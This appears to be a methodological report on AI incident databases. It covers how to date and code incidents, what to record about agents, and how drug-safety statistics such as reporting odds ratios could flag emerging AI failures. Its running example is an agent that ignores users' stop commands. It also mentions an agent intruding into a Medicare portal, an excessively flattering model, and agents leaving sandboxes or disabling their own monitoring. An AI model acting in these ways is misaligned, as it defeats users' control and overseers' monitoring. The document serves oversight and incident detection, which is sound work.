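Paeth and colleagues found that even the date of an incident could be unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. Nobody could say exactly when the harm from the algorithm began or ended.

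Under the database's current rules, editors record the date of the event if they can, otherwise the date of the first harm, and as a last resort the date of a lawsuit or news article. A single date field can therefore hold several kinds of date. An analyst needs the event date to tell whether failures rose after a software update, and also needs the report date to correct for reporting delay. A database should store both, along with the date on which someone first noticed the problem.

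Causes are even harder to record, because an editor has to judge what would have happened without the AI system. Developers who have lost the relevant logs may not know either. One classification scheme used with the database, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with this by having coders mark each fact as "known" or "potential" and keep the text that supports it. An analyst can then count the known cases and check whether adding the potential ones changes the result.

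The extent of harm may also be uncertain, especially when thousands of people are each harmed slightly. A database can then record a range, as Mengesha and colleagues did for the self-harm entries.

Severity ratings can be unreliable. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Engineers in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reached 0.89 when they used a written rulebook to sort service failures into four causes. The two studies used different measures of agreement and different kinds of record, but the engineers also had an easier question. Coders should record deaths, money lost and whether the user recovered lost files, and leave the severity score to be calculated later.

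### A failure without a code

Classification can lose a new failure even when every report reaches the database. Suppose a new agent sometimes carries on after its user tells it to stop, and nine users report this in three months. The database has no code for this failure, so each coder picks the closest available category.

| Code | What the user described | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Data loss | The agent went on deleting files | 3 |
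| Unauthorised access | The agent kept using an account after the user ended the task | 2 |
| Financial loss | The agent completed a purchase that the user had cancelled | 2 |
| Software malfunction | The stop button had no effect | 2 |

An analyst who looks only at codes with at least three reports, a common minimum in signal tests, will see one of the four codes. Even that code is misleading, because three reports of lost files suggest a problem with deletion or backups. None of the coders made an obvious mistake, but the list of codes acted as a hidden reporting threshold that the new failure did not meet.

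The delay can be large. In the earlier example, the third report reached the near-miss database after 12 weeks on average. If only one in three reports goes into the largest category, the third report in that category arrives after 36 weeks on average, and 360 failures occur by then instead of 120.

A fixed list can also remove events altogether. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) compared 286 incidents with a list of 171 work tasks and dropped roughly a quarter of the incidents because they involved no task on the list. That was reasonable for a study of those tasks, but an early warning system should examine the unmatched incidents first.

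Drug safety databases reduce the problem with a fixed hierarchy of terms called MedDRA. Coders record a patient's complaint of "feeling queasy" at the lowest of five levels, under the broader term "nausea", which belongs to a group of digestive symptoms within gastrointestinal disorders. Analysts can count at whichever level suits the question. The organisation that maintains MedDRA regularly adds terms, and safety reports keep the reporter's own words, so a coder can return to them.

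If the top level of a hierarchy for AI consisted of types of harm, the nine reports would still have been split among different branches. The coder needs to record the behaviour separately from its consequences. All nine could then go under "failure to obey the operator", even if the list had no specific term for ignored stop commands. Somebody would still have to read the reports in such broad categories, notice the common feature, create a new code and apply it to older records.

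The AI Incident Database already pairs specific labels with broad ones, such as ChatGPT with chatbots. But its four core fields cover the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, not what the system did. An analyst looking for ignored stop commands must therefore search the titles, short descriptions and original reports for words such as "stop", "cancel" and "abort". This works well once someone suspects the failure, if users described it in words the analyst thinks to try.

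### Language models as coders

Language models can search by meaning and recode thousands of old reports when an analyst thinks of a new question. Mengesha and colleagues have the analyst define the question in four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. For the example above, the question might be how many of the users who tell an agent to stop each month find that it carries on. A model then checks every incident in the database against the definition. On the question about chatbots and self-harm, the model's average agreement with human raters was 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the humans, although only four people took part.

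This method is better at tracking a known failure than at finding a new one, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their program does not report a trend if either period contains fewer than three full matches, so it cannot report one for a new failure, which has no matches in the earlier period.

Error rates vary greatly between codes. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software security records, under 20 risk codes. They measured *precision*, the share of incidents under a code that belong there. It was 93% for the best codes and 13% for a narrow one covering attacks on the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text. If three reports carried that narrow code and the errors were independent, there would be a 66% chance that none belonged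 there. On a separate set of 46 incidents involving agents, the method reproduced only 26% of the existing labels.

Rarity alone can cause low precision, which Lambros and Wilson blame mainly on overlapping categories. Suppose that ten of 10,000 reports concern a new failure. A model finds nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, or about 50. Its precision is only 15%, but a person can read the 59 flagged reports in a day. For early detection, it is better to let the model flag too many reports and have a person check them, because a genuine report that the model rejects may never be checked.

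Average agreement scores can hide this weakness. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified responses to incidents, and two human coders agreed well overall but had an agreement score of only 0.17 on one subcategory. Database maintainers should therefore test coder agreement separately on the rare codes that matter to them.

A database should also record which model coded each incident. When MIT ran eight models three times on the same incidents, the most consistent model gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent 69%. Changing the model can alter the counts even if nothing has changed in the world. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been applying the new one to older entries, which is the right remedy. MIT's experiment also made each model choose a single category per scheme, which would record only one failure for an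 agent that both leaked data and ignored a command.

### What to record about an agent

An ignored stop command can have at least three explanations. The command may never have reached the model, the model may have received it and continued anyway, or the model may have stopped while a tool it had started kept running. The user sees the same thing in each case, but the developer has to fix a different part of the system.

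Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that incident reports include information that could help distinguish such causes: the exact model and system version, relevant parts of the activity log with private details removed, and a description of the agent's tools and what they allowed it to do. Developers would keep the complete logs, including the model's written reasoning, and a history of changes to the system. That reasoning is useful evidence, though it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

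Public catalogues record much less. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository shared only six data fields in 2024: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, the developer and the deployer. The product's name was not among them. The AI Incident Database now has a field for the systems involved, but a name alone, such as GPT-4o, does not identify a version.

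The table combines the proposals of Ezell and colleagues with the needs described above.

| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | The number of the session or agent run | Finding the log and spotting duplicates |
| Dates and times | When the event happened, when someone noticed it and when they reported it | Comparing failures before and after an update |
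| Product and version | The agent product, the underlying model and the exact version of each | Separating a fault in the model from one in the product |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could read, change, buy or delete, and who gave it access | Identifying other users at risk |
| Instructions | The task and any attempt to stop or correct the agent | Telling disobedience from a careless request |
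| Behaviour | The reporter's own words, with a separate code | Recoding the report when a new failure gets a name |
| What ended the event | A safeguard, a person or luck | Finding near misses |
| Consequences | Injuries, losses and what the user recovered | Applying different severity thresholds |

Few users could complete this form, so a database that required every field would receive fewer reports. A user can reasonably supply the product, the approximate time and a description of what happened. The developer can add most of the rest if the report includes a run identifier. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI already lets users attach a conversation's identifier to their feedback. If the version is missing, the developer can often work it out from its update records and the time of the event.

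This works only while the logs exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if they violated its policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, so logs kept for only 30 days could have been deleted before then. Keeping every log for years would be expensive and bad for privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents with riskier tasks or tools, such as those that can make purchases from a user's account, even before anyone has reported a problem.

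## Comparing the mix of reports across AI systems

Suppose a database holds 12 reports of agents built on model X that carried on after their users told them to stop. Outsiders don't know whether people ran model X agents 100,000 or 100 million times, so they cannot turn the 12 reports into a failure rate. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. As Suling and Pigeot explain, spontaneous reports cover only people who had a problem after taking a drug, not everyone who took it.

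Regulators therefore compare shares of reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*. If liver failure makes up 8% of the reports on one drug and 2% of the reports on all others, the drug stands out, however many people took it. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the method assumes that the other reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of which have no link to the reaction, so together they show how often it would appear in reports anyway.

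### The two-by-two table

The calculation needs four counts. In this hypothetical database of 10,000 reports, 500 concern model X.

| | Ignored a stop command | Any other failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | *a* = 12 | *b* = 488 | 500 |
| All other models | *c* = 60 | *d* = 9,440 | 9,500 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

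Ignored commands make up 2.4% of the reports on model X and 0.63% of the rest, so the PRR is 3.80. The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*)

Here it is (12 × 9,440) / (488 × 60), or 3.87. The two measures are close because the behaviour is rare in both rows.

With only 12 reports, some of the excess could be luck. The usual 95% confidence interval for the ROR is calculated on a logarithmic scale:

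ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*)

The square root is 0.32, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 2.07 to 7.24. The smallest count, 12, contributes 1/12, which is about four-fifths of the sum under the root, so thousands more reports on other models would hardly narrow the interval.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) list the customary cut-offs in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. For the ROR, analysts require at least three reports (sometimes five) and a lower confidence limit above 1. They may apply the same rule to the PRR, or require three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic, which measures departure from chance, of at least 4. Model X passes both versions, with a chi-square of about 18.

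A combination that passes is called a *flag* here, and it is a reason to read the reports. The drug safety term is "signal of disproportionate reporting", but *flag* is shorter and avoids confusion with a signal that someone has already examined.

The ROR depends partly on how many other failures are reported for a model, so an ROR of 3.87 does not mean that model X is 3.87 times as likely to ignore a command. If the developer fixed half of the model's other failures and left this one alone, the 488 other reports would fall to 244 and the ROR would double to 7.74, although the model had become safer and ignored commands as often as before. A low ROR does not show that a model is safe either, since the model may fail in many other ways.

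Researchers misuse reporting odds ratios (RORs) often enough that the habit has a name, "pharmacovigilance syndrome". Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 randomly selected drug studies, many of which overstated the causal link or used the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs. Ranking AI models by ROR would repeat the mistake of using the ratios to compare safety.

### Shrinking small counts

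Both ratios become unstable when the counts are small, which is easiest to see by comparing the observed count with the count expected if model and behaviour were unrelated. The expected count is the model's total multiplied by the behaviour's total, divided by all reports. For model X that is 500 × 72 / 10,000 = 3.6, so the 12 observed reports are 3.3 times the expected number. For an obscure model with an expected count of 0.01, a single report would be 100 times the expected number, and that report might be a mistake.

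Bayesian measures deal with this by starting from the assumption that nothing unusual is happening and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. This pulls ratios based on few reports strongly towards 1, an effect called *shrinkage*. The centre that runs the World Health Organization's drug database uses the *information component* (IC), a logarithm to base 2. A simple version, which *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine* applied to eye drops, adds half a report to each count:

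IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means the observed and expected counts are equal, and each increase of 1 means the ratio of observed to expected doubles. For model X the IC is log₂(12.5/4.1), or about 1.6. The usual test requires the lower 95% limit of the IC to exceed 0. That limit is about 0.6 for model X, using the approximation from the atropine study.

Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts cuts the obscure model's ratio from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or 2.9. The ratio for a model with 30 reports where 10 were expected falls only from 3.0 to 2.9. The two models now have almost the same IC, but the lower limit is −2.2 for the obscure model and 0.9 for the other, so only the second would be flagged.

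The US Food and Drug Administration uses a measure called the *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM), which uses the whole database to determine how much to shrink each ratio of observed to expected reports. The calculation first estimates how these ratios vary across all pairs of drugs and reactions, then combines that distribution with the count for each pair. The usual cut-off requires the lower end of a 90% interval, called EB05, to be at least 2.

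A single table is not enough to calculate the EBGM, but a simplified version gives a rough value. If the ratios across the database followed one gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the EBGM for model X would be about 2.7 and the EB05 about 1.7. The actual method uses a mixture of two gamma distributions.

| Measure | Model X | Lower limit | Customary cut-off | Flag? |
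|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.80 | | PRR at least 2, chi-square at least 4, three reports | Yes |
| ROR | 3.87 | 2.07 | Lower limit above 1, three reports | Yes |
| IC | 1.6 | 0.6 | Lower limit above 0 | Yes |
| EBGM (simplified) | 2.7 | 1.7 | Lower limit at least 2 | No |

The same 12 reports thus pass three tests and fail the fourth, mainly because the EBGM's cut-off is stricter. Suling and Pigeot note that shrinkage removes many false alarms but can also lower a real problem's score until it no longer stands out. According to the European Medicines Agency, different measures can perform about equally well with suitable cut-offs, so the choice of cut-off matters more than the choice of measure. An AI database could reasonably use the ROR, which is easy to calculate and explain, and add the IC as a check on small counts.

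### What a severity threshold does to the test

If the database now accepts only events above some level of harm, and a quarter of the reports in every cell qualify, the counts become 3, 122, 15 and 2,360. The ROR is still 3.87 because the factor of one quarter cancels out of the fraction. The confidence interval widens to between 1.1 and 13.5, so the behaviour only just passes the ROR test. The lower limit of the IC drops to about −0.7, so the behaviour fails the IC test.

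If only a sixth of the reports qualify, two remain in the first cell. That is below the minimum of three, so the analyst doesn't run the test. The behaviour is as disproportionate as before, but the analyst can no longer detect this from the database.

A real threshold would seldom remove the same share of reports from every cell. Suppose model X's agents move deleted files to a trash folder, while most competing agents erase them permanently. When one of model X's agents ignores a command, the user can usually recover the files, so the event falls below the threshold. If one in 12 of these events qualified, compared with a quarter of all other events, the first cell would hold a single report. Even if the analyst ignored the minimum, the ROR would be only 1.3. The threshold would have hidden the model's tendency to disobey because the trash folder limited the damage.

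The European Union made the opposite change for drugs, lowering its reporting threshold in November 2017. Since then, companies and national authorities there have had to send non-serious reports as well as serious ones to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. In *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021) found that non-serious cases rose from under 25% of European reports to 61.6%.

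Candore and colleagues then ran the ROR test with and without the non-serious reports. Including them added 5,981 flags and removed 1,337, a net rise of 5.5%. Sensitivity, the share of known reactions that the test flagged, rose from 10.8% to 11.2%. Precision, the share of flags that matched a known reaction, stayed at 13.6%. Much of the rise in flags may have come simply from having more reports, because the number of flags still rose by 4.4% when they shuffled the non-serious reports to pair drugs and reactions at random.

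The lower threshold did not greatly improve detection, though the extra reports did not make the flags less precise. Two features of the European system limited the possible gain. It screens only reactions on a list of important medical events, and it already held so many serious reports that the minimum count was less of an obstacle than in a small database.

Near misses by AI agents may also be more useful than non-serious drug reactions, because a near miss is often the same failure as a serious incident but with a luckier outcome. A mild rash is usually little evidence of whether a drug causes liver failure.

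### Why some underreporting cancels

Drug databases can miss most adverse reactions. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) cites comparisons in which doctors had reported as few as one reaction in 70. The paper also proves that some kinds of underreporting do not affect the reporting odds ratio (ROR), a result that applies equally well to AI incident reports.

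Let *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* be the true numbers of failures behind the four cells. Suppose the chance that someone reports a failure is one factor that depends only on the model, multiplied by another that depends only on the type of failure. Call the model factors *m*₁ for model X and *m*₂ for the others, and the failure factors *e*₁ for ignored commands and *e*₂ for everything else. The expected numbers of reports are then

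*a* = *A* *m*₁ *e*₁, *b* = *B* *m*₁ *e*₂, *c* = *C* *m*₂ *e*₁, *d* = *D* *m*₂ *e*₂

and therefore

ROR = (*A* *m*₁ *e*₁ × *D* *m*₂ *e*₂) / (*B* *m*₁ *e*₂ × *C* *m*₂ *e*₁) = *AD*/*BC*

Each factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so all four cancel. It doesn't matter that model X has unusually vocal users, or that people report ignored commands more readily than wrong answers. This leaves the odds ratio among the failures that occurred. That ratio doesn't measure failures per use, which would require knowing how many times each system was used.

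The PRR has this property only approximately. If people became ten times as likely to report ignored commands on every model, the first column of the original table would hold 120 and 600 reports. The ROR would remain 3.87, but the PRR would fall from 3.80 to 3.30. The difference is small for rare behaviours and grows as a behaviour makes up more of the database.

The cancellation fails when the chance of reporting a particular failure on a particular model differs from what the two factors imply. If the chance of reporting an ignored command on model X is *k* times what they imply, the ROR is also multiplied by *k*. Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as an example. Patients and doctors expect it from chemotherapy and rarely report it, but they report it when it follows terbinafine, a drug people often take to improve how their nails look. Similarly, users might not report an invented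 fact from an experimental chatbot but complain about the same error in an expensive legal assistant.

### When publicity creates a flag

Publicity is the most obvious cause of a pairing effect. A rise in reports caused by attention rather than by more events is called *stimulated reporting*. Whether it distorts the ROR depends on what the attention leads people to report.

Suppose ignored commands make up the same share of failures on model X as on all other models, so the true odds ratio is 1. A widely shared story then makes some kinds of report four times as common, although the systems' behavior has not changed.

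| What people report four times as often | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the story) | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Every failure of model X | 40 | 4,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Ignored commands on every model | 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Ignored commands on model X | 40 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 5.8, so the false flag looks highly reliable. The interval measures only random variation, so more stimulated reports would narrow it around the wrong answer. The last row also best matches news coverage, since a typical story names one product and one thing it did.

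Attention to one product can also increase reports about related products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn for causing severe muscle damage, reports of the same damage rose for other statins. Cutroneo and colleagues describe this "ripple effect", but add that recent studies have found stimulated reporting less important for drugs than people once thought. It may matter more for AI databases. Nearly all the incidents in a catalogue compiled from the news attracted publicity, so its editors cannot treat publicity as an occasional source of distortion.

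The main check is to follow the ratio over time. If model X already had an ROR near 4 before the story appeared, the story cannot explain it. The analyst should separate the reports by the date the database received them, because a user prompted by the story may report an event from months earlier.

An analyst can also ask how strong the pairing effect would have to be to explain the excess. For diclofenac, a painkiller, van der Heijden and colleagues found an ROR of 10.8 for severe allergic reactions and thought it unlikely that selective reporting alone could explain an ROR that high. For model X, people would have to be 3.87 times as likely to report this pairing to explain the whole excess, but a single popular post could easily make them roughly twice as likely to report it, which would be enough to bring the lower limit down to 1.

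### Failures that need two ingredients

Dividing one odds ratio by another can cancel some pairing effects. Van der Heijden and colleagues studied reports of heart failure symptoms among people taking diuretics, which remove excess fluid. The odds ratio was 1.29 for people who were not also taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 for those who were. Doctors may report heart failure on diuretics unusually often or unusually rarely, which would distort both figures. If the painkillers don't affect that tendency, both figures are distorted by the same factor, and dividing one by the other removes it. The link was 2.35 times as strong in people who took both drugs.

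AI systems often combine a model with separately made tools, so this method could be valuable. Suppose model X has an ROR of 1.5 for ignored commands when its agents work without a browser and 6 when they use a particular browser tool. Press coverage of model X might have inflated both numbers, but the fourfold difference would remain, and engineers would have reason to examine the connection between the model and the browser. The method would fail if the coverage was specifically about model X using that browser. It also requires reports that record which tools the agent had.

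### Masking by a heavily reported failure

Publicity can also hide a problem. Suppose model X becomes excessively flattering after an update, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and 2,000 users report it. These reports raise the second cell of the original table from 488 to 2,488. The 12 ignored commands now make up less than 0.5% of the model's reports, and their ROR falls from 3.87 to 0.76, even though nothing about the ignored commands has changed. This effect, called *masking*, does not contradict the cancellation result, because that result assumes that publicity affects all the failures in a cell equally.

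A scandal about a competitor's model can have the same effect. If another model drew 400 more reports of ignored commands, the third cell would rise from 60 to 460 and the ROR for model X would fall to 0.50. When two models share a fault, reports about each can therefore hide the fault in the other, or reports about the more notorious model can hide it in the less notorious one.

Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the reports that seem to cause the problem. Removing the 2,000 complaints about flattery, or the 400 about the competitor, restores the original 3.87. For an AI database, it would be sensible to do this automatically for the few largest groups of reports, because an analyst who sees no flag has no reason to suspect that one is hidden.

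### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of comparison group can change the result as much as masking does. Suppose all 500 reports on model X concern agents, while most of the 9,500 reports on other systems concern chatbots and image generators, which are seldom told to stop. The remaining 1,500 concern agents and include 58 of the 60 ignored commands reported for other systems. Compared with these agents alone, model X has an ROR of 0.61, so it looks rather better than its direct competitors even though it looks bad against the whole database.

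The first result suggests that agents in general have a problem with stop commands, and the second that model X is not the worst of them. An analyst who compared agents only with each other would miss the general problem because every product shared it. The European Medicines Agency similarly warns that an analysis restricted to patients who mostly take one class of medicine may not reveal an effect of the entire class.

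Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise starting with the full database and making narrower comparisons afterward. Their example is a cancer drug that damages the heart. Comparing it only with other cancer treatments could hide a real flag, because several of those drugs also damage the heart.

Some studies have good reasons to begin with a narrower group. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer*, applied all four measures to 38,117 reports and compared each drug only with other drugs in reports on that cancer. This kept them from attributing some problems to the drugs that the cancer itself causes. A study of AI incidents could similarly compare agents that do similar work.

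The type of work affects the mix of reports because customers choose systems for particular tasks. In the Dutch reports that van der Heijden and colleagues examined, diuretics had an ROR of 1.58 for signs of heart failure, as expected for drugs that doctors prescribe to treat heart failure. If businesses choose model X for long tasks that people often interrupt, its agents have more opportunities to ignore a command. The ROR would then partly reflect what customers ask the model to do.

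Reports of deliberate misuse should be kept separate from reports of malfunctions. The European guideline advises against comparing how often reports mention abuse or overdose of different medicines, because those words describe different circumstances for each product. If a comparison of AI systems combined scams and influence campaigns with malfunctions, the results would depend on which tools criminals prefer. A popular image generator could seem unusually good at following instructions because so many of its reports were about misuse.

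Larger databases can also be divided into subgroups that are tested separately. The European guideline reports that, in large international drug databases, this detects more real reactions and gives fewer false alarms than a single overall test, and that age and region are the most promising ways to divide the reports. For AI, the obvious divisions would be model version, product and type of task. Small databases may not benefit because each subgroup would have too few reports.

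### Thousands of combinations and few reports

An early warning system tests every model against every behaviour, because nobody knows in advance which pair matters. Suling and Pigeot point out that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions produces 225 million two-by-two tables. An AI database with 200 models and 100 behaviours would produce 20,000. If no model differed from the others, chance alone would put the lower limit of the confidence interval above 1 in about 2.5% of the tables, or 500, provided every table held enough reports for the interval to be accurate.

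The three-report minimum removes many of these, since most tables in a small database are nearly empty. It is still easy to overlook how many tests lie behind a striking result. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which had not dealt adequately with multiple testing. (Running the same tests again each month adds further false alarms and requires its own correction.)

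Analysts who get too many flags can raise either the minimum ratio or the minimum number of reports. The European guideline recommends raising the number of reports, because a real reaction may involve only a slight increase in risk, and a higher minimum ratio could exclude it however many reports arrived. But a higher minimum count delays detection. In the earlier example, where the near-miss database received one relevant report every four weeks, raising the minimum from three to five would extend the average wait from 12 weeks to 20.

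New models are the hardest case because they have few reports and may not be on sale for long. If 2.4% of model X's reports concern ignored commands, the database needs an average of 125 reports on the model to get three about ignored commands. At ten reports a week, that takes about three months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The analyst could combine versions of a model to reach the minimum sooner, but this weakens the signal of a fault that exists only in the latest one. Suppose six of 100 reports on the newest version concern ignored commands, compared with three of 400 on its predecessors. The ROR is 10.0 for the newest version alone and 2.9 for all versions together. If the records identify the version, the analyst can run the test both ways with little extra work.

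Drug regulators sometimes require fewer reports for new products. EudraVigilance's screening normally requires five reports, but three are enough for drugs under additional monitoring, according to Candore and colleagues. The extra attention seems justified because precision tends to decline the longer a medicine has been on the market, according to the European guideline. An AI database could apply the lower minimum to any model in its first few months.

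Analysts should examine reports of the most alarming events without waiting for a statistical test. The European Medicines Agency recommends a short list of "designated medical events", which are often caused by medicines and which reviewers should examine whatever the statistics show. A similar list for AI might include an agent leaving its sandbox or disabling its own monitoring. One report of either would justify reading the logs. Analysts could reserve disproportionality analysis for behaviours that look unremarkable in a single report.

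### How well the tests find known drug reactions

The most useful evidence on early warning comes from the European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010). The paper looks back at 405 important reactions that regulators added to the official information for 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. It examines when a PRR test requiring at least three reports and a lower limit above 1 would have flagged each reaction.

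The test would have flagged 217 of the reactions, or 53.6%, before regulators noticed them by other means, with an average lead of 2.45 years. It would have flagged another 79 later than the regulators did, and it missed 109, or 26.9%, throughout the period. It would also have produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction found early. That is a good result for such a simple calculation, but a doctor who recognises something strange in one patient can still detect a reaction sooner, and the agency recommends using the test alongside other methods because of the reactions it misses.

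In *Adverse drug reaction signal detection via the long short-term memory model*, Cao, Chi and colleagues (2025) compared all four measures on reports from Guangdong province, China. They used 448 problems that experts had confirmed through on-site investigations as positive cases, along with 1,928 negative cases.

| Measure | Known problems flagged | Negative cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
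| ROR | 68% | 41% |
| PRR | 68% | 42% |
| IC | 74% | 39% |
| EBGM | 45% | 15% |

The EBGM, which looked the most cautious in the example of model X, gave far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the real problems. Suppose 1,000 combinations in an AI database had enough reports to test, and ten reflected real faults. At the rates in the table, the ROR would find about seven of the ten and raise 410 false alarms, while the EBGM would find four or five and raise 150. Someone would have to read 60 flags to find each real fault with the ROR, or 34 with the EBGM.

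Those workload estimates are probably too high. Cao and colleagues used the same four measures to select their negative cases, so the false-alarm rates may not represent ordinary combinations. The European study also needed only 7.2 evaluations for each early success. The studies define success differently, so the 10.8% sensitivity that Candore and colleagues reported is not directly comparable with the 68%. Their list included every reaction in the official product information, and 81% of those had never appeared in a spontaneous report to the database, so no analysis of its reports could have found them.

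Cao and colleagues also trained a neural network on the text and other details of the reports. It found 95% of the known problems and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the negative cases. But it learned from hundreds of confirmed examples, and its inputs included assessments that hospitals and officials had already made. A new AI incident database would have neither, so the simpler tests are a more realistic starting point.

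A preliminary search found no published study that applied disproportionality analysis to AI incidents, so its accuracy for this purpose is unknown. The public catalogues are poorly suited to a first attempt because they seldom identify the version of a model and rely heavily on news. A better trial would use complaints that a large company received about several models over the same period. The European Medicines Agency advises organisations to measure a test's performance on their own databases before relying on it. For AI, developers would need to confirm which past complaints came from real faults and when they discovered each fault, so that an analyst could check whether the test would have flagged it sooner.

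## Finding a denominator

Disproportionality analysis can show that ignored stop commands make up an unusual share of the reports on model X, but not whether the failure is becoming more common. Suppose reports of ignored stop commands rise from 12 in one quarter to 36 in the next. If the model's other reports also triple, the reporting odds ratio stays the same, and the analyst can't tell whether the model got worse or more people started using it.

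To find out, the analyst needs to divide the count by a *denominator*, the amount of use. Reports per run tripled if use stayed level, but fell by 40% if people ran model X's agents five times as often in the second quarter as in the first.

Dividing reports by use still leaves some distortion, because reports per run also rise when people report a larger share of failures. The AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and one of its editors attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

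### Choosing the unit

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. For a car, miles are a fair measure of that. AI agents have no equally obvious unit, and the choice can reverse a comparison, as in this invented month for two agents. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.)

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 20 |
| Users | 100,000 | 40,000 |
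| Runs | 1 million | 2 million |
| Hours of autonomous action | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens | 400 billion | 100 billion |
| **Incidents per 100,000 users** | 40 | 50 |
| **Incidents per million runs** | 40 | 10 |
| **Incidents per million hours** | 80 | 200 |
| **Incidents per trillion tokens** | 100 | 200 |

Agent A has four times as many incidents per run as Agent B, but less than half as many per hour. Both rates are correct, and they differ because A's runs last 30 minutes on average and B's last three minutes, so each of A's runs leaves more time for something to go wrong. The hourly rate suits a manager who wants to leave an agent working overnight. Someone with a fixed job to hand over needs the number of incidents per completed job, because A may finish in one run what takes B several. The table does not give that number.

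For a specific failure, the best denominator is the number of times it could have happened. Suppose all these incidents were ignored stop commands, and users gave 20,000 such commands to A and 2,000 to B. Then A ignored 0.2% of them and B ignored 1%. A developer could count the stop commands in its logs, but an outsider could not.

The easier units all have weaknesses:

- User counts are often public, but they miss changes in how much each person does. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If the number of users rises by half and each sends twice as many messages, exposure triples.
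- A session can be one question or a conversation that goes on for weeks. A rate per session would hide a danger found mainly in the long ones, such as the delusions that some ChatGPT users developed.
- Token counts depend on how wordy a model is. A new version that writes out longer reasoning would have fewer incidents per token without being any safer.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a fair comparison of crash rates must account for geography, road type and operating conditions as well as miles driven. They treat exposure as part of the question an analyst is asking, not as a correction to make afterwards.

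### Self-driving cars

California is an unusually good place to see what a denominator adds, because companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used these records to check how much could be learned from the AI Incident Database alone.

The study borrows the idea of phases from epidemiology and defines six. A type of incident may have no recorded cases, be rare, or be expanding rapidly. It may also be *endemic*, meaning that it persists at a steady level, either with or without effective controls. In the sixth phase, controls have made it rare. Each phase suggests a different response, from watching for new cases to audits and enforcement.

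The researchers compared monthly counts of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with California's collision reports from January 2019 onwards. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. News coverage might lag behind the crashes, so they also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and no shift produced a statistically significant result.

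The study then assigned every month to a phase using each source separately. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062. (The study gives the overlap as 85 months, although its stated dates span only 74.) The sources could have agreed in at most 46% of months, because the database had no incidents in the other 54%. Those months were therefore in the first phase according to the database, but California had at least one collision every month and so was never in that phase.

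News reports can badly misrepresent risk. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the incident database showed slightly more risk in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The researchers attribute this to a burst of media coverage.

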